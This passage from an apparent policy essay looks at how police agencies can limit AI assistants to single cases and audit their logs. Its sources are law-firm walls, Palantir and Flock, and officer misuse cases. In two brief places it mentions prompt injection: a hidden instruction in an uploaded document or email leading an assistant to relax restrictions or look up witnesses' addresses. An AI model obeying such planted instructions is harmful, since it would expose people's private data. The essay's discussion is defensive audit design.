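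Asking for a case number at each prompt controls less than asking for one per session, because the number only labels the prompt. The assistant can still search everything the detective is allowed to see, and its context may hold material from his earlier work. If he reads a sealed file for one case and then asks a follow-up question under another case's number, the model may draw on material from both cases. When the number is set for a whole session, it determines what the assistant can reach. The detective also enters it only once, so he has less reason to paste in whichever number is handy.

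### From purposes to cases

Database researchers had a similar idea long before chatbots were connected to case files. Agrawal and colleagues proposed "Hippocratic" databases, which store, for each kind of data, the permitted purposes, the outsiders who may receive it and how long to keep it. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) sets out a rule for deciding individual requests.

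Purposes form a tree in their system. "Criminal investigation", for example, might branch into "burglary", "fraud" and "traffic". Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited ones, P. The user states a purpose, p, and the system grants access only if both of these hold:

- p is in A, or lies below something in A
- p is not in P, and lies neither above nor below anything in P

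This rule can deny access to an officer who states too broad a purpose. Suppose a victim's medical notes may be used for any criminal investigation except traffic work. An officer who states "burglary" can read them, but one who states "criminal investigation" can't, because that purpose includes traffic work.

Purpose-based access control is weak because the system checks only whether the user's role permits the stated purpose. A burglary detective can pass the check by choosing "burglary", no matter whom he is looking up. Byun and colleagues' model lets administrators attach conditions to a role, such as a particular duty, the time of day or the computer in use. Assignment to an open case could be another condition. The result would be roughly a matter-scoped session, in which the purpose is narrow enough to check.

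The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) reports that the idea now works across whole data warehouses, using automatically generated views that mask data according to the declared purpose. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) follows the same line of research through to AirGapAgent, an AI assistant that receives only the user data its task needs.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes authorizing tools for each request rather than for a whole session. Software turns each request into a short-lived certificate that permits only the tools the request justifies. A request for help with a letter would not allow a criminal-history search, even by someone entitled to run one. Neither a certificate nor a session can prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose.

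### The walls inside law firms

Law firms have to keep some client matters apart, using barriers called ethical walls. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026), an essay published by the legal AI company Harvey, gives the example of an associate who moves from a team defending a company to a team suing it. The firm blocks access to documents, restricts email groups and sometimes puts the teams on separate floors. If the wall fails, a court can disqualify the whole firm from the matter.

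Many of these walls block a few named people from a matter that stays open to the rest of the firm. Others allow access only to people on a list, which is closer to what a police case needs. Harvey's *Release Notes* (2026) cover both types.

The larger difference is that a law firm has an opponent with a reason to prove a leak. Pereyra points out that a court will want evidence of who was behind the wall, when it went up and whether it worked. Someone whose neighbour looks her up in a police system rarely finds out, so an agency that borrows the design has to check for itself that the wall works.

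### What the products enforce

Pereyra argues that a matter should be a "hard security boundary" and that an AI agent should skip any document it can't confirm belongs to that matter. He also writes that Harvey enforces walls at every layer, from retrieval to output. The company's help pages describe a looser control, in which people walled off from a matter can't see or receive threads that have its number attached. Matter numbers are optional by default, though a firm can require one before users share a thread. The help pages describe no limit on what the assistant may retrieve for the person who started the thread.

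The labels can also be wrong. According to Harvey's *Client Matters Numbers*, a number stays active across all tools until the user changes it or logs out, so a lawyer who forgets to switch will file one client's work under another's number. Some set-ups also let users create their own numbers. Harvey's *Client Matters for Admins* explains that administrators can prevent this and can block any query without a number. A police force would want both restrictions.

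Palantir's data platform, Foundry, comes closer to a real boundary. An administrator defines a scoped session as a set of markings, labels that control who may see a piece of data. According to Palantir's *Configure scoped sessions*, users choose a session when they log in and must already hold all its markings. Administrators also decide whether anyone may work without a scoped session. To confine people to cases, someone would have to create and retire a marking for each case.

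In the AI coding assistant made by Snowflake, a data-warehouse company, nobody can remove or relax a restriction on a chat until the session ends, according to *Restricted Session Scope*. The rule is worth copying because without it, a user could relax the restriction halfway through, or a hidden instruction in an uploaded document could get the assistant to do it.

Some police products keep the assistant within one case and others don't. Longeye, an AI tool for analysing evidence, keeps each case file self-contained and uses only what police upload to it, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*. Thirty-five agencies are in the early stages of adopting it. The company separates cases to keep evidence reliable, but the separation would also limit snooping in other cases. A detective could still create a case and upload his wife's text messages,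 unless something also checked that the case was real.

Some vendors sell assistants that draw on agency data beyond a single case. Peregrine's *Investigate with complete context* advertises an assistant that links case evidence to all the agency data the user is allowed to see and finds connections such as "a phone number appearing across unrelated cases". Motorola's Assist Chat also connects users to their agency's data and case histories. According to Police1, Motorola promised every public safety agency a free starter edition. Some departments may therefore get an agency-wide assistant before considering one limited to a single case.

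### Memory and uploads

Starting each session with an empty context does little to keep cases separate if the assistant has long-term memory, which carries information from one conversation into later ones. In January 2026 Harvey planned a memory feature that firms could limit to a user, client or matter, according to LawNext's *Harvey announces plan to develop memory enabling users to retain context* (2026). The version Harvey announced in August in *Memory is Here* (2026) applies across all of a user's work, and memory limited to a matter is still in development.

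The preferences that the August version stores can include sensitive facts. One of Harvey's own examples is an instruction to keep emails to a certain general counsel short because he reads them on his phone. A detective might similarly tell an assistant to keep messages to Joan Pike vague because her husband reads them. That drafting preference reveals a sensitive fact about a witness, and the assistant would keep using it in all of the detective's other cases.

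Misra and Kapoor, in *Why legal agentic memory systems need a fiduciary standard*, propose a stricter design for Thomson Reuters, which sells a competing legal assistant. The software stamps each memory with its matter when saving it and checks the boundary again at every read, to keep other matters' memories from reaching the model. A memory with the wrong stamp would still end up in the wrong matter, so their claim that the design makes leaks between matters impossible is too strong. They also want the assistant to learn working methods from many matters, and ask readers how widely a memory should be shared, from one matter to the whole organisation.

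*Purpose IR* (2026) separates what an assistant may read to produce an answer from what it may keep afterwards. For example, the assistant might read a whole interview to work out when a van left, then keep only the time. The safest starting point for a police force is a simpler rule that no memory passes between cases except writing preferences that users type into their settings, and those must not mention anyone.

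A detective can also carry facts between cases by saving a summary from one session and uploading it to the next. Palantir (2024) describes markings that stay with data as people transform it inside the platform. These would identify the copied file, but not a paragraph he retypes or facts he remembers.

### Work that crosses cases

Suppose the detective suspects that one crew committed burglaries in three districts. A strict session hides the evidence that would prove it. A supervisor can approve a joint session for the three cases, but someone must first know which cases to join. The software could help find them by searching every case for a suspect's phone number and returning only the matching case number and the name of its lead investigator, whom the detective can then call. This would work for phone numbers and plates but miss looser links, such as a burglar's habit of entering through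 the bathroom window. A department with many unsolved burglaries may find that limitation unacceptable.

General questions are easier to handle. In the middle of a session, the detective may want to know how burglary differs from theft. Sending him to a separate chat would keep the case log tidy, but that chat would have fewer controls, and he would soon start pasting case facts into it. The assistant should answer inside the session without opening any records, and the log can mark the turn as general.

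A sergeant with forty cases can't open forty sessions to find out which cases are late. She needs an overview of dates and assignments, and can open a session when she wants to read a file. Giving supervisors a standing role that covers every case would exempt the people with the widest access from the session's limits. Rank doesn't guarantee good behaviour. For example, the Sharonville officer whose plate searches were flagged was a lieutenant. NHS England states in its *Contract explainer* that its national data platform enforces strict access controls based on role and purpose. But it now plans to give some outside staff, including Palantir's, "admin" roles with broad access to identifiable patient data instead of approving access case by case, according to Digital Health's *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data* (2026). The NHS and Palantir say that strict controls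 and oversight remain.

### Detecting drift

A session flexible enough to be useful also lets the conversation drift away from its case. Software can check for drift by looking for new names or a change of topic.

The name check repeats, at each turn of the conversation, the comparison with the case file that picked out Tyler Boone. It flags new people who come up in an honest investigation, and it misses anyone targeted for private reasons who is already in the file.

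For the topic check, an embedding model can measure how far each new prompt is in meaning from a summary of the case, and the software flags any prompt that is too far. The software should compare each prompt with the summary, not just with the previous prompt, because a conversation can move from a fraud case to questions about a neighbour in small steps. The check wrongly flags harmless asides and misses private questions phrased in the language of the case.

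Even a fairly accurate check would interrupt often. If it wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest prompts, and its mistakes were independent, a session of 30 honest prompts would have a 60 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The true rate is unknown, because there seem to be no published tests on investigators' conversations. A flag should therefore lead to a question or a mark in the log rather than end the session.

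### A fraud file and a neighbour

Suppose an investigator is working on the case of Dale Whitcomb, a roofer who allegedly took deposits and never did the work. The investigator is also quarrelling over a fence with his neighbour, Paul Renner, who isn't in the file. The session can search earlier police reports only for people in the case, but the investigator can add someone by giving a reason.

| Turn | What he asks for | Session limits | Name check | Topic check |
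|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the complaints against Whitcomb | Open only this case's file | No flag | No flag |
| 2 | Whether keeping a deposit counts as theft | Allow an answer without records | No flag | No flag |
| 3 | A politer version of his request for Friday off | Allow an answer without records | No flag | False alarm |
| 4 | Earlier reports on Luis Ferrer, who cashed two of Whitcomb's cheques | Hold the search until he gives a reason | False alarm | No flag |
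| 5 | Earlier reports on Renner, "a possible victim" | Hold the search until he gives a reason | Correct flag | No flag |
| 6 | When Renner is usually out, going by those reports | Allow it, since the reports are now in the session | No flag, since Renner is now on the list | Possible flag |
| 7 | A firm letter to a neighbour about a fence | Allow an answer without records | No flag | Correct flag |

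The software allows the search for Renner once the investigator types that Renner may have paid Whitcomb for a roof. It then treats Renner and Ferrer the same, although two cheques in the file support the search for Ferrer and nothing there supports the one for Renner. The fence letter looks as innocent as the request for Friday off when read alone.

A reviewer who reads the whole session sees that the investigator looked up a supposed victim who had never complained, asked when the man was out, and then wrote to a neighbour about a fence. If he had asked the same things in separate chats, each with a case number, the entries would be scattered among the rest of his week's work. The session keeps them in order under one stated purpose, so the reviewer can check how each turn relates to Whitcomb. If he had written the letter at home, the reviewer would have less to go on but could still see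 the unsupported reason for searching for Renner.

This works because the Whitcomb case is narrow. If the investigator were assigned to "organised fraud, northern district", with 600 people in the file and no end date, one more possible victim would hardly stand out. An agency can split such an operation into lines of inquiry and give each its own session. It can also borrow from Byun and colleagues by giving sessions with vaguer purposes access to less data, so that the district-wide case allows a search for names but not for medical notes.

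Neither measure helps if the private question fits the case. If Renner had really paid Whitcomb for a roof, the investigator could have gone through his neighbour's finances in an ordinary fraud session, and every turn would have looked proper. A police force could check for conflicts of interest before assigning anyone to a case, as law firms do, but its records are unlikely to include a quarrel over a fence.

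## What to record, how long to keep it and who may read it

A reviewer could understand the fence letter only because the prompt log recorded the whole conversation. A log of only times and case numbers would have shown an investigator working steadily on a fraud case. So the agency has to decide what each entry will contain long before anyone reviews it.

### What an entry should contain

The table shows a real plate-reader log entry beside an invented one for the burglary detective's request about Tyler Boone. The real entry records a search by Houston police in October 2024. It comes from van Pelt (2025), *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, with the officer's name and the plate hidden. Van Pelt runs Have I Been Flocked?, a website that campaigns against Flock's cameras and collects Flock logs obtained through public records requests.

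| Field | Question it answers | Houston's plate search | The request about Boone |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Who asked? | Redacted | Detective, badge 2217 |
| Time | When, and was he on duty? | 4 October 2024, 05:00:47 UTC | 12 March 2026, 14:06:31 UTC |
| Device | Did the request come from a work machine? | No such field | Burglary squad laptop 18 |
| Case and reason | What was it for? | Case blank, reason "INV" | 26-04817, "Pike named Boone in this morning's interview" |
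| Full prompt | What did he ask? | One plate (redacted), past seven days | "Any earlier reports on Tyler Boone, who Pike says was driving the van?" |
| Tool calls | What did the software search? | A "lookup" across 5,888 camera networks | Police reports naming Tyler Boone, all years |
| Documents retrieved | What did it find? | No such field | One passage each from reports 23-11802 and 24-00967 |
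| Reply | What did he learn? | No such field | Full text |
| Model version | Which software wrote the reply? | No such field | Model build and version of the standing instructions |
| Refusals and overrides | Did a control step in? | "Moderation" field, blank | Held at 14:05 for a reason, then allowed, no override |

The log has to store the assistant's reply, because a reviewer can't reliably reproduce it by rerunning the prompt. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, and the agency may have replaced the model since. A plate search is easier to check, because a reviewer who knows the plate and the dates can rerun it, at least until the system deletes the sightings. The log also needs the passages the model received, since documents can change. If a clerk corrects report 24-00967 in April, a reviewer in May needs the passage the model received in March.

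Each entry also needs a session number and a turn number, so that a reviewer can read a follow-up like "And her sister?" in context. The assistant should attach one request number to the prompt and to every database query that follows from it, and the database should log that number along with the detective's name. A reviewer who starts from a suspicious query can then find the prompt behind it, even if the assistant queries the database through a shared account.

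An assistant also needs a separate log of changes to the system, because none of these fields would show that an administrator had switched off the case check for an afternoon. Flock has such a log. It covers password resets, sharing permissions and new watchlists, according to Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026), an internal review from a small city in Oregon.

### Requests that were refused or abandoned

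Suppose Flock's keyword filter blocks an officer's plate search because he gave "immigration" as the reason, and he tries again with "investigation". The second search looks like ordinary work unless the log also shows the blocked attempt before it, which suggests he was getting round a ban.

In the email describing the filter to California agencies, Colwell didn't mention whether Flock logs blocked attempts. Van Pelt, an opponent, claims the company has announced that it doesn't, though the "Moderation" field in Flock's logs might hold some record of them.

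Abandoned requests are weaker evidence of misuse but still worth recording. A detective might type his ex-wife's name, see a prompt for her connection to the case, and close the window. That entry alone could be a mistake, but it is more suspicious if he searched for her new partner ten minutes later under a burglary case number.

Recording should start when the user sends a prompt. Capturing text as people type would fill the log with half-formed thoughts, and staff would soon write their prompts somewhere else and paste them in.

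The log should also keep blocked tool calls that the user did not request. If an assistant summarising a suspect's email tries to look up witnesses' addresses, the blocked call may be the first sign of a hidden instruction in the email.

### Making the log hard to alter

Append-only storage accepts new entries but rejects edits and deletions until a preset date, even from an administrator. This stops a supervisor from changing or removing an embarrassing entry, but someone who controls the storage itself can still replace the whole log.

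Chained hashes make such a swap detectable. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text. Changing one comma produces a different code, and finding a second text with the same code is practically impossible. In a chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry 102 = H(hash of entry 101, contents of entry 102)

If a police chief edits entry 101, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But if he holds the entire log, he can recompute them all in seconds. The chain reveals the edit only if someone else has a copy of a later hash. The system could send the newest hash to the city auditor every hour, and the chief's rebuilt chain would not match it. The auditor could also detect if he cut off last week's entries, which would leave a shorter but otherwise valid chain.

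The auditor learns nothing about anyone's prompts from a hash, but can't use it to restore a missing entry. To make that possible, someone outside the department has to hold a full copy of the log, preferably encrypted with a key that a different office keeps.

Deleting an old prompt would break a chain that includes its text. The usual solution is to chain only a hash of each prompt, computed together with a random number, and store the prompt and the number separately. The agency can later delete both without breaking the chain, and without the random number nobody can test guesses about what the prompt said.

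These methods protect an entry after the software has written it. They can't show that the entry was true, or that the software wrote one for every request. Comparing the assistant's log with the databases' own logs reveals some of the missing entries.

In June 2025 Flock's Langley wrote that the company permanently preserves every search and its reason in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras the search covered. Van Pelt (2026), in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, compared daily downloads of the public search log from West Des Moines, Iowa. Between 23 and 24 March about 7 percent of the entries changed. Some disappeared, and an equal number of new entries with different times and identifiers replaced them.

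Van Pelt considers this fatal to any audit based on the log, though he allows that the log may draw on several databases that aren't always available. His examples suggest that the cause may be carelessness rather than tampering. In all seven swaps he printed, the new entry had the same reason field as the old one and fell in the same clock hour. For example, a search at 8:37 pm was replaced by one at 8:26 pm. An export that shows one of several similar searches from each hour, and doesn't always show the same one, would produce this pattern. Van Pelt also hasn't confirmed the problem in the fuller logs that police use. With published hashes, an outsider could at least have told whether the underlying record had changed.

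### Thirty days or an official record

In a privacy assessment of its own use of USAi, GSA (2026) states that it keeps raw prompts and replies for 30 days for troubleshooting and security, then deletes or sanitises them. It also keeps a redacted version for analytics, but gives no end date for this. Account and access data are kept under separate schedules. After a month, GSA could probably show that an employee had used the assistant on a certain afternoon, but not what the employee had asked.

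Thirty days is a short retention period for catching misuse. The Sharonville audit caught a lieutenant long after his first improper search, but a similar audit of raw prompts at the GSA would find nothing older than a month.

Other agencies on USAi set their own rules. Under the GSA policy from the free trial, they may use their logs for audits or an inspector general's inquiry until the platform deletes them. An agency that wants to keep prompts longer presumably has to export them before then.

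The trial policy also states that the vendors of the AI models can't see prompts, replies or uploads. The GSA assessment lists "AI Service Providers" among the recipients of prompts and replies, under contracts that forbid training on them. Both could be true if the providers are cloud companies that run the models and the vendors are the firms that built them. A promise that no vendor keeps data is good for privacy, but it can leave the agency with the only copy. Once that copy expires or someone inside the agency deletes it, an investigator can't get the data from anyone else.

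The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), a memo from its chief information officer, orders those in charge of AI systems to retain "all user interactions, including prompts" as official records. It also requires them to identify which parts of each exchange qualify as records, so the rule is probably narrower than "all" suggests. The memo sets no retention period and refers them to the existing schedules. The GSA uses a schedule for "transitory" records, which are still records, so the two bodies seem to disagree less about whether a prompt is a record than about how long it stays useful.

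How long agencies keep a prompt should depend on what it asks for. Thirty days is plenty for a request to shorten a memo. Agencies should keep a prompt that singles out a person for at least as long as they could still discipline or prosecute someone for it, which may mean years. Software will sometimes misclassify a prompt, so agencies should always keep the less revealing fields, such as user, time, case number and databases searched, longer than the text.

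An agency also needs a way to suspend deletion when a complaint arrives. Flock, which now recommends deleting plate sightings after seven days instead of 30, is introducing a similar "Evidence Mode" for data that detectives need in an active case, Watford reported for the news service Stateline. But suspending deletion helps only if somebody suspects misuse before the records are deleted.

### Releasing prompts to the public

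Under the U.S. Army memo, prompts that qualify as government records are open to requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act. Two states have been less willing to release them.

The public broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen Pennsylvania state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. The governor's office refused, arguing that the chats were a kind of working notes. A February 2026 ruling by the state's open records agency will probably keep many of them closed, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026). Kentucky's attorney general also found that Louisville's government could withhold its employees' ChatGPT logs, because people use such tools to brainstorm (*“Preliminary” by Policy?*, Kentucky Law Journal website). The question is still open in California, where at least one city has received a request for "generative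 AI records" (Choi, *Public Records Act Meets AI*, 2026).

The comparison with notes is reasonable for a half-finished letter, but it seems wrong for a prompt that makes the software search a criminal-history database, because that search intrudes on someone's privacy. Releasing the full prompt could harm that person again, so an agency could publish the date, the type of request and whether it had a case number, without the text.

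Courts can need prompts for a different reason. The law firm Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes a case in which a court relied heavily on prompts and outputs to reconstruct how the government made decisions. The government did not at first hand over material showing that ChatGPT had been used. When it did, the material confirmed that the court had received false statements. If those prompts had been deleted after 30 days, the court might never have found this out.

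Disclosure can also make a log less informative. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that a police intelligence centre in the Houston area warned officers to be "as vague as permissible" about why they were using Flock, because the public could obtain the logs. With an AI assistant, the written reason is more likely to become vague than the prompt, because officers need a specific prompt to get a useful answer.

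### A log full of other people's secrets

*Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (Van Pelt, 2025) shows a Houston log entry in which someone had typed a person's name, birth date, phone number and an aggravated assault offence. By Van Pelt's count, the search and those details went to more than 3,000 agencies. Someone else pasted an entire report on a fatal hit-and-run into the case-number field. Van Pelt suggests limiting the field to 420 characters. That is sensible for a form, but it would not work for an assistant because users are supposed to paste reports into it.

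Much larger leaks have happened. At least four police departments released complete Flock logs without removing the license plate numbers, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. One file listed more than 700,000 searches by hundreds of agencies in June 2025, including officers' names and reasons for searching, such as "drug trafficking". People exposed in such files included crime victims. EFF also had unredacted logs but chose not to publish them.

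A prompt log would contain far more, including witness statements that detectives had uploaded, guesses about suspects who turned out to be innocent, and facts about the staff. For example, an employee who asked the assistant to help word a request for cancer leave would put her diagnosis in her employer's log.

The GSA assessment says USAi's logs are for security, support and administration, not employee surveillance. It concludes that the system needs no public notice under the federal Privacy Act, because the agency doesn't regularly look up personal information by name. But it also lists reports on individual users' activity. Reviewing an employee for misuse means pulling up that employee's prompts, so an agency that starts doing this routinely may have to reconsider whether it needs a public notice.

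### What Flock removed from its logs

Flock gives each police department two main logs. The organization audit covers searches by the department's own officers, and the network audit covers everyone's searches of the department's cameras. Both have a "Text Prompt" field, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People Not Cars* reports that officers can search some Flock cameras for people by describing them in ordinary words, and that some of these searches mention a person's race or signs of political affiliation. An auditor can learn more about the purpose of such a search from its wording than from the reason field.

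In December 2025 Flock reduced the information shown in the network audit. In *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, an email to police in Niles, Illinois, Colwell (2025) wrote that the audit would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the "vehicle fingerprint" or the typed reason. It would still include the searching agency's name, the date, the offence type and a search number. He wrote that the company made the change to protect active investigations and officers' safety. The copy of the email is on van Pelt's site, but 404 Media obtained an email with the same title and quoted matching passages.

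It is less certain when the changes took effect. Colwell wrote that they were planned for 31 January, while a police department told a records requester that Flock had updated the system on 11 December. The typed reason seems to have remained in the audit, at least for a time. The Woodburn Police Department downloaded its network audit on 18 December and analysed how many words the reasons contained. Have I Been Flocked? still lists the reason and the case number among the fields.

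The leaks make Flock's concern about safety hard to dismiss, but it could have hidden plates and names only in the copies meant for the public. Instead, as 404 Media points out, it withheld them from the police departments that own the cameras. According to Have I Been Flocked?, those departments had only ever seen shortened versions of outside officers' names, such as "J. Smi". Together with a plate, a shortened name was often enough to notice one officer repeatedly searching for the same car.

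A department that wants to question an outside agency's search must now contact that agency and quote the number. Woodburn's log held about 3.3 million searches by 4,734 agencies in ten months, so Woodburn could check only a handful this way. The searching officer's own department can still see everything, but that offers little protection if its chief is running the searches, as in the Georgia case.

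Flock could have protected both sides by replacing each name and plate with a code that stays the same from one search to the next. Woodburn could then have seen that user K7 had searched for car R2 eighty times, and asked for an explanation, without learning the user's name or the car's plate. The codes would have to depend on a secret key, because a computer could hash all of the roughly 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits and match an ordinary hash to its plate.

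The same method would suit a prompt log. Reviewers could start with coded names, times, case numbers and the databases searched, and open the text of a session only after giving a reason. The system should log each time they open the text, because a reviewer with a grudge could learn more from a colleague's prompts than from most police files. The technicians who maintain the log don't need a key to the text to check that the log is running.

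## Choosing which log entries a person should read

Woodburn's log of 3.3 million searches is too long for anyone to read, so a police department has to choose which entries a person reviews. It can pick entries at random, look for unusually high totals, flag risky patterns such as a search for a colleague, or set aside every entry it can explain from other records and read the rest. All of these methods need structured fields such as the user, the time and the person searched for. An AI assistant's tool calls have such fields, but the prompts that lead to them are free text and need a different kind of screening.

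### What a random sample finds

Random sampling is simple, and staff can't predict which entries a reviewer will open. But it is bad at finding rare misuse. If 1 request in 10,000 is improper, the chance of finding at least one improper request in 500 random checks is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5 percent. A reviewer would have to check about 30,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

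Even if all 500 sampled requests are proper, up to 0.6 percent of the requests in the full log could still be improper, at the 95 percent confidence level. In a log the size of Woodburn's, that would be nearly 20,000 searches.

A sample is more likely to catch someone who looks up the same person repeatedly. Court documents show that a Milwaukee officer searched Flock for his romantic partner 124 times, according to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. The table shows the chance that a random 1 percent of all entries would include at least one of his searches, and the chance for officers who made fewer or more searches.

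| Improper searches by one officer | Chance of at least one in the sample | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 124 | 71% | 35% |
| 400 | 98% | 91% |

A single entry would probably seem normal, so the 71 percent is less reassuring than it looks. The Milwaukee officer gave "investigation" as his reason every time, although no active investigation involved the plates, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. (The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists nearly 180 searches because it includes those for the woman's ex-partner.) Even if the sample included two of his entries, a reviewer would have to notice the same plate among hundreds of others.

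Sampling officers is better than sampling entries. The reviewer picks an officer at random and reads all of that person's recent searches, sorted by plate, so that 124 searches for one car are obvious. A department with 200 officers that reviewed 10 each month would have a 46 percent chance of reviewing any given officer within a year.

### Counting every search

Software can count repeated searches across the whole log, so a department doesn't have to find them by chance. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, had the necessary data in its audit logs but didn't use it this way. Between January 2025 and July 2026, one of its deputies, Karl Gwynne, searched 381 times for a woman he wanted to date, the television station Tampa Bay 28 reported. He made 300 of the searches on plate readers and the other 81 in four other databases, and he was off duty for 207 of the 381. The office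 looked into the searches only after a media inquiry about the high number.

Sheriff Bob Gualtieri said the office did run audits, "but we were not focusing on high quantity." Asked whether the office would have caught Gwynne without the inquiry, he said he couldn't answer. Gwynne resigned and now faces criminal charges. The sheriff said Gwynne admitted using the databases because he wanted a relationship with her.

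Two simple checks would have singled him out. One counts each user's searches for the same person across all databases, since someone who spreads searches over five systems can look unremarkable in each. The other compares search times with the shift roster.

A department should also count searches by target. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, several deputies allegedly ran more than 100 Flock searches of one man's car after he complained about a deputy, according to the Institute for Justice. A count per license plate would reveal this pattern even if each deputy ran too few searches to stand out in a count per user.

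A user can have a high total for legitimate reasons. Gualtieri pointed out that detectives on narcotics or terrorism cases may check the same vehicle repeatedly. A reviewer therefore has to compare the total with the case file, and should expect many flagged users to have a good explanation.

Someone who runs few searches can still commit serious misuse. A second Pinellas deputy allegedly looked up a 17-year-old girl he had met at a restaurant, found her mother's address and gave a false reason for at least one search. He seems to have run far fewer searches than Gwynne. The broadcaster KSL reported in November 2026 that a Utah detective had looked up the car of a girlfriend's estranged husband under the number of a closed case. A check on search volume would have missed that search, but a rule comparing each search's date with the case's closing date would have flagged it.

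Many of the cases in the Institute for Justice's database involve hundreds or thousands of searches. Large totals are the easiest to find and prove, so these cases may not be typical of misuse. The database also includes two investigators in Hall County, Georgia, whose department fired them over "at least" two and four searches, respectively.

### Relatives, colleagues and celebrities

Hospitals have long used fixed rules to flag risky accesses. UNC Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, combines personnel data with its medical-record access log to find staff who open the chart of a colleague, relative, neighbour or VIP, according to its *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record*. Imprivata (2015), which sells access-monitoring software, says such rules typically define a colleague as a patient who works in the employee's department, and a relative as a patient with the employee's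 last name. It warns that these flags often produce many false alarms. Imprivata has a commercial interest in criticising the rules, but a last-name rule will plainly flag a nurse called Smith for treating unrelated patients called Smith.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2018) examined 8 million accesses from one week in a large medical-records system. Some high-risk flags came up more often than theory predicted. One likely reason is that hospital staff often get treatment where they work, so their colleagues have to open their charts.

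Hedda and colleagues then looked for clinical reasons for these accesses, and five simple reasons explained 16 to 43 percent of them. For every 1,000 flags, software could clear 160 to 430, leaving 570 to 840 for a person to check. The researchers describe their figure as a minimum because a proper access may have a reason that isn't among the five, so the unexplained share doesn't measure misuse.

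Stricter criteria can produce a list short enough for a hospital to act on. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a trial of warnings to staff at a large academic medical centre. The monitoring system looked for people outside the patient's care team who had no permission to open the chart, and it flagged 444 employees in the first seven months of 2018, or about two a day. A privacy office could look into that many, provided the hospital's lists of care teams are accurate.

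A police department could similarly compare searches with its employees' names, home addresses and cars. This should catch people like the South Carolina lieutenant who allegedly ran 2,700 improper searches for himself, fellow deputies and people he knew. But personnel files don't list former girlfriends, who are among the most likely targets.

Court records could fill part of that gap. In Shively, Kentucky, an officer allegedly searched for his child's mother thousands of times even though she had a protective order against him. Software could check every search against the protective orders that name the department's staff. A match should go to a reviewer immediately, because few such searches will have a good explanation and the person searched for may be in danger.

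### Clearing the searches that other records explain

Explanation-based auditing starts by clearing the accesses that have a recorded reason, whereas fixed rules start by looking for suspicious ones. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) developed the method in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, using a University of Michigan hospital log with more than 4.5 million accesses.

For each access, the software looks for a chain of records that leads from the patient to the employee who opened the chart. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. If Dave also opened Bob's record, and Bob had an appointment with Dr. Mike, who works with Dave in paediatrics, the chain runs from Bob through Mike and the department to Dave. An appointment between Alice and some other doctor would not explain Dave's access unless another record connected the two doctors.

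The software searches the database for types of chain that account for many accesses, and an administrator decides which to accept, so nobody has to write all the explanations by hand. The database lacked some useful facts, such as which nurses worked with which doctors, so Fabbri and LeFevre had the software infer groups of people who work together.

The method explained over 94 percent of the accesses. The 16 to 43 percent that Hedda and colleagues found is compatible with this, because they tested only high-risk accesses and allowed only five reasons. But the method still left up to about 270,000 of the 4.5 million accesses unexplained, and Michigan's system recorded more than 4 million accesses in one week. A hospital would have to rank the unexplained accesses, for example by putting those to colleagues' and relatives' records first.

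An explained access can still be improper, particularly if the chain is weak. The paediatrics example would also clear a doctor who was just curious about a colleague's patient, and in a small police department where everyone belongs to one unit, a similar rule would clear everybody. In another of the paper's examples, an access counts as explained because the same doctor had opened the record before. Under that rule, Gwynne's first search would clear the next 380, so a police department should not accept an earlier search as a reason unless the first search has its own explanation.

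The software would clear the burglary detective's search for Kevin Marsh at once, but it couldn't clear his search for Tyler Boone until it had the interview notes. The software should give more weight to records that somebody else created, such as a dispatcher's entry for an emergency call. If an officer's own note is enough, he can write the explanation for his own search.

It is unclear how much of a police log this method could explain, because patrol officers often act on what they happen to see, whereas hospitals schedule much of their work in advance. The method might explain more entries for an AI assistant used within a single case than for a plate reader, because the assistant's software already records which case each tool call belongs to.

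### How misuse came to light

In Savannah, Georgia, the police department's own audit flagged an account with unusually many searches. The account belonged to an officer who had given her password to her husband, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent. IBTimes UK's *ICE Agent Ran 983 Secret License Plate Searches on Mostly Hispanic Drivers* reports that he used the account for 983 searches between January and July 2026. He told investigators that everyone he looked up was an ICE target, but the department did not share its Flock data with ICE. Checking search volume exposed a shared login that few reviewers would have guessed from the entries themselves.

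The wider inquiry in Savannah led to the firing of six employees, and state investigators arrested four of them. The department credited its system audits, including Flock's Audit Assistance tool, and has since started weekly audits.

Elsewhere, people outside the department often noticed first. In Milwaukee, one of the victims entered her plate on the site Have I Been Flocked? and found the searches. The Georgia woman whose former boyfriend was a police chief learned from the same site that he had searched for her and her daughter about 600 times. State agents arrested him after she complained to a court and then to the local sheriff, and he died before his trial. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found that many of his searches were made between midnight and 4 am, and a simple check on search times might have caught them.

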